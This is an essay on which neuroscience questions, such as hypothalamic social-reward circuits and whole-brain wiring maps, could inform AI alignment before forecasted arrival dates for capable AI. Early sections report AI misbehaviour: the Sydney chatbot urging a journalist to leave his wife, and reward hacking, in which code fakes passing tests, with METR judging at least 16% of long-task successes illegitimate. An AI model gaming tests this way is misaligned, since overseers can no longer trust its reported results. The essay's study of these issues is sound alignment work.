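# Which neuroscience questions could inform AI alignment within ten years

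## The brain regions, the AI terms and the ten-year limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some researchers think studying the brain could help solve it. People and other social animals have inborn drives to seek company, care for their young and mind what others think of them. If neuroscientists understood how the brain produces those drives, engineers might be able to build similar ones into an AI system.

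A funder or researcher can back one narrow question, such as which cells in a mouse's brain make it seek out other mice after days alone, or a very broad goal, such as a complete wiring map of a mouse or human brain, which might later help with thousands of narrow questions. The narrow question is cheaper to study and may have an answer sooner, but it could turn out to be the wrong question. Either way, the answer is useful only if it comes before engineers build the AI systems it would inform. The ten-year limit falls at the end of 2036, and several forecasters expect very capable AI well before then.

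### Alignment and reward functions

The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, treats alignment as one part of AI safety, which covers all work to reduce harm from AI. It gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot in the Bing search engine that the journalist Kevin Roose tested in February 2023. Sydney's messages described a desire to hack computers, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife, though nobody had designed it to behave this way. Sydney could do little damage because it could only talk, but newer systems operate computers on their own.

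Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns a situation into a score.

Suppose engineers want an AI system to repair faulty software, and they give it one point for every automatic test the software passes. The system can earn points by fixing the fault, or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which leaves the fault in place. The reward function gives both methods the same score, so training strengthens whichever one the system finds. Researchers call the second method reward hacking.

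This happens in practice. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed test runs on tasks longer than eight hours. It judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). These runs were tests, not training, but training with the same scoring would have rewarded the cheating.

A better reward function is hard to write because nobody knows how to express "be kind" as a formula. Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher writing in Asterisk, divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, the category that includes reward functions. Animal brains use many such signals. A reward for survival or reproduction alone would come far too late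 for a young animal to learn from, so evolution produced intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding.

### How engineers train large language models

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. Engineers first train the network to predict the next piece of text, adjusting the weights after each error. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, gives the example of a network learning to output "you" after "Pleased to meet". After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the network contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any kind of author. At this stage it is trained only to match the text, with no hand-written reward for good behaviour.

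Engineers then train the model to respond to instructions, and they begin using reward signals at this stage. In one common method, people mark the better answer in each of many pairs. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward function for reinforcement learning on the LLM. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly, and the result is the reward.

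LLMs do have reward functions, but these act on a system that text prediction has already shaped. An animal's brain generates rewards from birth and keeps learning from them, whereas an LLM's weights stay fixed once training ends. Asterisk notes that no current AI learns fully continuously. Marblestone concedes that if LLMs can reach general intelligence without continuous learning, the theory of the brain he favours is of little use for understanding AI safety.

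### Neurons, regions and wiring maps

A neuron is a cell that carries signals as electrical pulses. It passes them on at synapses, junctions where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to send a pulse. Some neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules such as oxytocin. Neuropeptides act more slowly, can drift beyond the synapse, and can change how a group of cells responds for minutes at a time. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together produce a particular behaviour or signal. A circuit-level question is about how identified cells do this.

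Dopamine neurons provide the best-known link between neuroscience and reinforcement learning. Some of them fire in a pattern close to what engineers call a reward-prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Several standard reinforcement-learning methods compute the same quantity. This match concerns how a brain learns from reward, but it doesn't explain how the brain decides what counts as rewarding, which is the part that matters for alignment.

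Three brain regions come up repeatedly in this subject. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain whose many distinct cell groups govern hunger, mating, aggression, parenting and other drives. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and includes the midbrain, which has sensory and action circuits that work without learning. One of these is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that can react to movement, faces and threats before the rest of the brain has finished processing the scene. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, handles most complex thought, and most of the knowledge it stores is learned.

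Asterisk cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the view that genes specify these regions in detail, while the cortex learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the two parts the steering subsystem and the learning subsystem. The cell-type finding is indirect evidence, since a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute.

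A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses between them. Researchers have a full one for the fruit fly's brain. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular brain does, through the same internal processes. A connectome shows which cells connect, but an emulation also has to reproduce what each cell does with the signals it receives.

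To answer a circuit-level question, a laboratory usually combines several tools. Take the mouse that seeks company after isolation:

- Recording, with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a cell is active, shows which neurons fire while the mouse is alone and which fire when it meets another mouse.
- Optogenetic stimulation switches chosen neurons on with light, after researchers have given those cells a light-sensitive protein, and shows whether their activity is enough to make the mouse seek company.
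- Silencing switches the neurons off and shows whether the mouse still seeks company without them.
- Tracing uses dyes or modified viruses to show where the neurons send signals and where they get them from.
- Single-cell sequencing reads which genes are active in each cell, so that researchers can sort neurons into types and find the same type again in another animal.

Recording alone shows only a correlation, so the stimulation and silencing experiments are needed to test for causation. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits of this kind in the mouse hypothalamus. Most of these tools involve surgery or altered genes, so most of the evidence comes from animals.

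### When the AI systems may arrive

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when very capable AI will arrive. Some of the gap comes from what they are forecasting.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median date is one with even odds on either side.)

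In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

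The method has obvious weaknesses. The inputs rely partly on surveys in which company staff estimate their own speed-up, and the forecasters suspect that staff overestimate it. A commenter on the post also objected that even a huge speed-up for human engineers doesn't show that the AI could work without them. But methods that used company revenue and task length gave similar dates, and a comparison with the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, gave an earlier one. The AI Futures Project judged that events were running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, was more cautious and put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

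These numbers were out of date within three months. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, at which point a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

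This forecast is uncertain because it rests mainly on one report about one company, and the forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

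Other groups give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and experienced forecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, reports that the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is also demanding, because AI has to outperform professionals in the top tenth of their fields across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

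Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, falls in between. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the site's early-2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In late July, Metaculus's own question list showed October 2032.

Recent results support the forecasts with earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that practised forecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd, who sat on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The panel's 2050 median therefore looks too late. But most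 of the misses Todd counts are about test scores and revenue, and they don't settle when AI will outperform professionals at nearly everything. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

The table shows what each central date would mean for two brain research projects, one delivering its answer in 2029 and the other in 2034.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Answer in 2029 | Answer in 2034 |
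|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2 years late | 7 years late |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | 1 year late | 6 years late |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Lifland) | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | 1 year early | 4 years late |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 2033 | 4 years early | 1 year late |
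| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI | 2050 | 21 years early | 16 years early |

Engineers could still use a finding that arrives after the Automated Coder to shape the more capable systems that follow. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would also give researchers more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

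Marblestone's own estimate is discouraging given these dates. He thinks testing and refining the theory he favours would require large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and that even with these, results would take "more than a few years".

Planning around a single date would still be a mistake. Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 because of one report, and it could move back. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AI takes longer.

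Probabilities are more useful here than medians. On Halstead's August figures, an answer due in January 2030 had a 40% chance of arriving before the Automated Coder, and one due in January 2035 had a 20% chance. If only answers that arrive in time count, the 2035 project had to be twice as valuable, or twice as likely to succeed, to justify the same funding. The November forecast lowers both chances. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, both projects would probably finish in time, and a funder could choose between them on scientific merit alone.

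## The case for studying the few circuits that compute social rewards

Byrnes thinks a handful of connected cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce much of human compassion, status-seeking and norm-following. If he is right, researchers can learn why people care about one another without understanding the whole brain. They would need to find those cell groups and work out what each one computes.

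He hopes the research will produce pseudocode, a readable outline of a program's steps that an engineer could build from without copying any neurons. Marblestone also supports the research but warns in Asterisk that even a perfect account of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

### Learning and steering

Byrnes's learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with more or less random connections and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides the rewards that guide this learning.

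*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares an animal's reward function with that of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. One small piece of AlphaZero checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program learns all of its strategy by training on that signal. An animal needs a far longer reward function because it has to eat, drink, avoid injury, find mates and get along with its group.

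The hunger circuit is one example of a steering circuit. When an animal is short of food, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the feeling of hunger, makes food rewarding, lowers fertility and dulls pain. A neighbouring group is active when the animal is full, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes expects social drives to have similar circuits, and experiments in mice have linked several social behaviours to particular hypothalamic cells.

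Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have mostly studied how rewards change behaviour, as in the work on dopamine, and much less how the brain computes them. He says almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly to learning. Hunger is an exception because it matters for obesity. He offers no count of papers or researchers, so this is an impression, but it matches Marblestone's complaint that AI researchers have neglected training signals.

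### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned concept

The hypothalamus can detect hunger from hormones in the blood, but no hormone or simple visual cue corresponds to "my friend is disappointed in me". That thought depends on concepts the person learned, which the cortex stores as unlabeled patterns of activity. Byrnes illustrates this with an imagined entry, "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

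The neural pattern that represents a particular friend didn't exist at birth and differs from one brain to the next, so genes can't wire it to a reward circuit. Knowing which brain area holds the pattern doesn't help much. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you might feel very differently than if the remark were about Fang, even though both remarks would use the same brain areas and the same kinds of data. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

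Byrnes points out in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online book on brain-like AI, that a learning algorithm needs a correct answer to learn from. A theory that says the brain learns the connection therefore has to explain where that answer comes from.

His solution starts with the crude senses of the steering subsystem. A detector in the brainstem can respond to a skittering movement and trigger alarm with no learning at all. A thought assessor is a small group of neurons that takes input from many parts of the learning subsystem and learns to predict one such innate signal. The simplest learning rule of this kind changes each connection by

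Δw = η (s − y) x

Here x is the activity of the input neuron, y is the assessor's prediction, s is the signal the steering subsystem actually produced, and η is the learning rate. Byrnes doesn't commit to this exact rule, but his theory needs all four quantities.

After a few encounters with spiders, the neurons that represent spiders, webs and a certain corner of the basement all predict alarm. The assessor's output can then trigger the alarm by itself, for example when somebody mentions a spider behind you. The steering subsystem doesn't have to represent what a spider is, because the assessor's output arrives on a connection that already means "alarm". Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors, each tied to a different innate signal, such as the signals for goosebumps, crying or running away.

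If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider runs past, the alarm goes off while the Taylor Swift pattern is active. The rule above would then make you fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem prevents this by controlling attention. The movement detector turns your eyes and head towards the spider and forces the visual cortex to represent what is in front of you instead of what you were imagining. The spider pattern is therefore active by the time the assessor updates.

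The steering subsystem can also change the learning rate, η. If it sets η to zero, the assessor keeps making predictions but stops learning. Byrnes illustrates this with goslings, which pick out a mother 13–16 hours after hatching. A crude image detector could then train an assessor to treat the large object in view as "mother". After learning stops, the gosling keeps following that object, whether it is the real mother or a boot. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply.

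### A friend in pain, step by step

Byrnes first applied these ideas to other people's feelings in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, posted in November 2024. The third preprint version, released in May 2026, combines the same elements: visual detectors in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control of attention and learning rates.

Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben shut his hand in a car door.

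1. Anna's own injuries have already trained a thought assessor. Its inputs come from the part of her cortex that represents how her body feels, and it has learned that the pattern for "this hurts" predicts the steering subsystem's displeasure signal. It learned only while she was paying attention to her own body.
2. Ben cries out. Detectors in Anna's brainstem respond to a human voice and face, and they switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)
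3. Anna's head and attention turn to Ben. Her cortex now represents Ben, the door and the trapped hand.
4. The flag briefly cuts her attention to her own bodily sensations. For a fraction of a second, the areas that represent feelings don't have to match the state of her body, so they settle on the feeling she associates with the scene, which is pain.
5. The assessor from step 1 receives the pain pattern and predicts displeasure. Its learning rate is now zero, so it doesn't update when no injury to Anna follows.
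6. A circuit in the steering subsystem combines the flag with the prediction. Together they mean that somebody else seems to be feeling displeasure.
7. Two more signals set the size and direction of the reward. One is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The other is physiological arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important. Ben is a friend and the situation is urgent, so Anna gets a strong negative reward and feels bad.
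8. Her learning subsystem links the negative reward to the thought that came just before it, "Ben is hurt". That thought becomes unpleasant, and anything likely to end it, such as opening the door, becomes attractive.

Byrnes draws steps 6 and 7 as a circuit diagram. The simplest way to write it as a formula is

reward = flag × friend × arousal × feeling

With the flag at 1, Ben's friend value at +0.8, arousal at 0.9 and his apparent feeling at −1, Anna's reward is −0.72. If Ben were an enemy with a value of −0.8, the reward would be +0.72, and she would enjoy his pain. If he were a friend but the encounter seemed unimportant, with arousal at 0.1, the reward would be −0.08. These numbers are invented to illustrate how one circuit could produce compassion, spite and near-indifference.

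Step 5 is important because an assessor that kept learning would eventually stop responding to other people's pain. Each time Anna saw someone hurt, it would predict displeasure, but she would be fine, and the error would weaken that prediction.

Beren Millidge, another researcher who links neuroscience to alignment, disagrees that empathy needs a special mechanism. He thinks it arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards. "My hand hurts" and "his hand hurts" have a lot in common, he argues, so a predictor trained on the first will also respond to the second. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes quotes this 2023 argument and replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

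If Millidge is right, engineers might get some empathy from any AI that learns to predict rewards, and they would have less reason to search the hypothalamus. Byrnes's reply seems stronger for an animal that keeps learning all its life, because the animal has many chances to correct the confusion. But his reply is an argument about algorithms, and only an experiment could show that brains stop learning at the moment step 5 requires.

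Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the thought assessors, and fairly confident about the control of attention, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". His best guess is that the flag is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He places the friend and enemy signals somewhere in the medial hypothalamus and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the cells.

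He does suggest how to look for the flag. Researchers would first find one of the brainstem's detectors for other animals, such as a face detector, then trace where it sends signals and test each target in turn. Laboratories already do experiments like this, so a neuroscientist could start testing the theory before settling its details.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In November 2025 Byrnes published two posts, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, about what this circuit would do in everyday life. He sorts its effects by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you.

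| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: it feels good when they seem happy and bad when they suffer | Approval reward: it feels good when they seem pleased with you and bad when they seem displeased |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

The same circuit can produce both sympathy and approval rewards because of when it fires. Eye contact and hearing someone say hello both activate it strongly. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so your brain learns to seek their good opinion as well as their happiness.

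Sympathy reward is meant to explain why people help each other, and part of why they find a principle such as "nobody should suffer" appealing. It also explains some bad behaviour. If Ben's suffering makes Anna feel bad, she can stop the feeling by helping him, but she can also look away, persuade herself that he is fine, or come to see him as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone doesn't look away. Part of his answer is approval reward, since it feels good to imagine being seen as kind.

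Approval reward is meant to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, want status and follow the norms of those they admire. Thought assessors let people get a faint reward just by picturing how they'd look to someone they admire. Byrnes suspects that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, though that number is a guess. The idea would help explain pride. It would also explain why people often follow rules when nobody is watching, since being sure they won't get caught doesn't entirely remove the bad feeling. This drive is interesting for alignment because an AI more capable than its overseers would have many chances to break rules unseen, but Byrnes has doubts about building human-like drives into an AI.

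His theory also predicts that if sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, step 7 would shrink both rewards, while hunger and other drives that don't depend on arousal would stay normal. Low arousal would then account for both a lack of compassion and a lack of shame.

The philosophy paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped to pass on norms. The argument gives some outside support to what Byrnes says about behaviour, but no reason to believe in his particular circuit.

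A commenter on the second post pointed out that approval reward can't explain how people started punishing liars. Punishing a liar wins approval only once everyone knows that people who value honesty punish liars. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters who want different dinners. Each gets angry because the other is in the way, and onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about. After that, people can show anger to win approval. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how the brain comes to treat a sister as an enemy.

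Answers like this one add a new part to the theory whenever somebody finds a problem. Another commenter said he couldn't tell whether Byrnes's explanations came from one consistent model, and suggested tests, such as measuring whether stage fright rises with the number of people looking at the speaker. Byrnes doubted that such psychology experiments could settle much. If anxious speakers looked at the audience more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, that they were avoiding it.

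The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post on why people want others to admire them, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. So there isn't much reason yet to trust the details of his psychological theory. But this is also a good reason to do the circuit experiments, because they could show more clearly where he is wrong. If researchers silenced a proposed "friend" cell group and the animal treated its companions exactly as before, he would have to give up that part of the theory.

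The number of circuits also may not be small. Byrnes likes the idea that one circuit explains so much, but he says evolution could just as well have produced two, three or seven. He already assumes separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared.

### Evidence from cell types, stimulation and birdsong

The mouse-brain atlases that Chen and Macosko review show the greatest variety of neurons in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions. Different areas of the cortex mostly contain the same types. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety, and Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

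Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, T = cNᵅ, where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types, and c is a constant. They argue that the exponent α is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. For example, doubling the neurons would raise the number of types by about 15% if α were 0.2 and by about 130% if α were 1.2 (these values are illustrative and don't come from their paper).

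They explain this by what the two subsystems do. A learning algorithm can store more with more copies of the same parts, which may be how the human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to chimpanzees' in about six million years. Specific innate rules each need different parts.

The pattern fits Byrnes's division well, but it is weak evidence about social rewards, because many of the cell types in the brainstem may have nothing to do with reward. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, which requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and constant adjustment to breathing. The preprint also isn't independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko credit him in the acknowledgements with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing. The cell counts come from separate work, but the interpretation is partly his and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

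Stimulation experiments bear more directly on motivation. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which activating particular cell groups produced thirst, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. They also cite cases in which doctors stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain of patients, who then felt despair or shame or became extremely generous. It is striking that stimulating such an old part of the brain can cause a social emotion like shame. But the current affects many kinds of cells at once and can spread to connected regions. These cases also don't show how the brain determines when a person feels ashamed.

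Byrnes also mentions a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from a restraint, but only when they felt friendly towards them. That looks like the friend signal in step 7. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain the behavior. Perhaps a happy rat makes a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding.

Songbirds provide better evidence that brains can compute rewards from something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises its own version thousands of times. Asterisk reports that dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs the song without changing it.

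The bird's brain produces this reward itself by comparing a sound with a memory, and the social situation turns the comparison on or off. Byrnes's theory requires both abilities. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for "my song matches my tutor's" and then uses it to train its singing, but the recordings he describes don't show this. Comparing two sounds is also much easier than working out what a friend feels, so the songbird evidence supports steps 1 to 3 of the example at most and leaves steps 4 to 7 untested.

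### Objections to dividing the brain in two

Puberty, gaining body fat and becoming dominant in a group all change the hypothalamus, so some neuroscientists would object that the steering subsystem isn't fixed. Chen and Macosko accept this but compare the changes to updating a variable in a program. Puberty makes sex more important relative to food, for example, but doesn't add a new rule. Experience, by contrast, can add almost any content to the cortex.

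This reply would fail if researchers found hypothalamic neurons storing open-ended knowledge, such as the identities of particular companions. The narrow programme could still be viable, because it depends on the rules for social reward being mostly innate, and some learning in the same region wouldn't change that.

A second objection is that the cortex has innate structure of its own. Chen and Macosko agree that genes specify its learning algorithms and tune them differently in each area, but they deny that genes specify much of the cortex's knowledge. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree and argue that people are born with specialised systems for learning language and understanding other minds.

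Simple innate cues may do more than these critics expect. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model of how infants might learn about hands and eyes. The model started with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. Hands cause many such events, so the model learned to recognise hands. Because people tend to look at their hands, it then used hands to learn where a person was looking. The model shows that a learner can get from a crude cue to a socially useful concept, although real infants may do it differently.

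This disagreement affects how useful the steering circuits would be to engineers. Step 4 works only if Anna's cortex can represent what Ben feels. If that ability comes from an innate system in the cortex, a copy of the reward circuit alone would lack something it depends on. An AI might learn to understand minds from human writing instead, but its concepts would then be quite different from the ones the circuit evolved with, and nobody knows how well the circuit would work with them.

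### Which part of the brain to understand first

Byrnes would also like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem as long as possible before they understand the cortex. He believes that the algorithms in the cortex and other learning areas are the main source of human intelligence, and that companies would start building superhuman AI almost as soon as researchers understood these algorithms. If nobody understood social drives by then, engineers might want to make their systems compassionate but not know how.

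He thinks neuroscience will probably proceed in the opposite order. Most researchers with the right skills study the learning areas, and the cortex may also be easier to understand because it repeats similar circuits, while the hypothalamus contains many unrelated ones. On this view, funding neuroscience in general could do harm by speeding up work on the cortex, so a funder would do better to pay specifically for research on social drives.

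The argument assumes that advanced AI will use algorithms like those in the cortex. If LLMs become superhuman without them, the order in which neuroscientists make discoveries won't matter much. Byrnes expects LLMs to stall before that point, but he accepts that if they don't, superhuman AI will come too soon for any other line of research to matter. The early forecasts in the previous section are a serious problem for his argument about order, even if he is right about how the brain works. Since developing the theory, he has moved his own work away from neuroscience.

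Byrnes's argument is also in some tension with Marblestone's. Byrnes treats research on steering circuits as safer because it wouldn't reveal how to build a powerful learner. But if Marblestone is right that AI researchers have neglected training signals, this research could also speed up AI development, because copying the brain's rewards for curiosity or play might make AI systems learn much faster. A funder could reduce that risk by choosing projects on compassion and approval over those on curiosity, but studies of the whole hypothalamus would reveal both kinds of reward.

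## The case for mapping or emulating whole brains

Anyone who picks a narrow question has to guess which cells matter before studying them. For example, Byrnes's best guess is that the flag for "thinking of a conspecific" is in one small part of the hypothalamus, and he could easily be wrong. Researchers could check that guess and thousands of others against a single wiring map of the whole brain.

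Some researchers want to go further and run a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Success would give them an AI with human motives, even if nobody could explain how the brain produces them. Emulation requires a map and much more, and would probably come decades after the map.

### One map for thousands of questions

Byrnes strongly supports mapping, and argued for it in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand neuron groups, each with its own function. A handful of laboratories, including Dulac's, carefully characterise about ten more of these groups each year, so characterising 3,000 would take about 300 years at that pace.

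Most of the groups presumably have little to do with compassion. If only 50 mattered, and researchers knew which 50, the same laboratories could finish in five years. Byrnes wants a map mainly to help researchers choose which groups to study. They would still have to do the slow experiments on living animals.

The search for Byrnes's flag, for example, starts from the brainstem's face detectors. With a full map, a researcher could follow their fibres on a screen instead of tracing them in one animal after another. She could list every hypothalamic group that receives signals from both the face detectors and the amygdala, where Byrnes places some of the thought assessors. Any such group would be a good candidate for the circuit that combines "this is another person" with "this hurts". Researchers studying loneliness or parenting could use the same map.

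Byrnes also considers mapping safer than most brain research. He argues that a wiring map of the cortex, like a list of an LLM's weights, mostly records what has been learned and reveals little about the learning algorithm. Neuroscientists already have thousands of detailed studies of cortical circuits, so a whole-brain map would add little there. In the hypothalamus, by contrast, the wiring reflects innate rules. This argument depends on his division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that follows innate rules. If the cortex has more innate structure than he thinks, a map would reveal that structure too.

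### Five brains for $150 million

The most detailed plan comes from Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in 2025. Their Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would map five brains from four species and publish all the data. They chose animals with contrasting social lives:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
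- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in a colony where a few animals breed and the rest work

Mice and voles are both rodents, so much of their wiring should match, and a difference in the hypothalamus would suggest where to look for what makes voles bond. A circuit that appears in all four species was probably conserved because it is useful. But the plan includes only one animal from each species except the mouse, and the two mice differ in sex, so a difference between a vole and a mouse could also be a difference between individuals. Researchers would have to confirm any promising difference in more animals.

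The initiative would run for five years:

1. In the first year, the team installs its microscopes, tests its methods and releases a pilot map on the scale of ten cubic millimetres.
2. By the end of the second, it delivers the full male mouse map, with labels for the major neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses) and cell types.
3. In the third, it labels the reward circuits and releases an online viewer that any AI laboratory can search.
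4. In the fourth, it adds the three other species and holds a public event at which alignment researchers hunt for steering circuits.
5. In the fifth, it completes the data, opens the facility to outside users and plans medical and computing spin-offs with government agencies.

The schedule gives no date for the female mouse. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and the other $100 million for staff, supplies and computing. Marblestone and Payne want Congress to fund this by adding $30 million a year to the National Science Foundation's budget.

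Marblestone and Payne would give the work to a focused research organisation, which is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, one product to deliver and a closing date. University laboratories find it hard to assign dozens of engineers to a single goal for five years, because their staff need publications and new grants. Companies have little reason to pay for a map that everyone can use for free. These are sensible arguments, but Marblestone and Payne aren't neutral. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio, whose technology the initiative would use.

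The second year looks hardest. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so the team would have to go from the pilot to a volume fifty times larger within a year. The US National Institutes of Health's own mapping programme, which began in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If the initiative started in January 2027, it would deliver the male mouse by the end of 2028 and everything else by the end of 2031. Even if every stage took twice as long, it would finish at the end of 2036, just inside the ten-year limit.

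Marblestone and Payne also make a medical case. They think autism, schizophrenia and depression partly reflect subtle differences in long-range wiring, and that researchers need a map of a healthy brain for comparison. An alignment funder therefore might not have to pay the full cost.

### What has to become cheaper

Researchers usually map a brain by cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images. It can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two together, so people check the results and correct them. This step, called proofreading, has been by far the most expensive.

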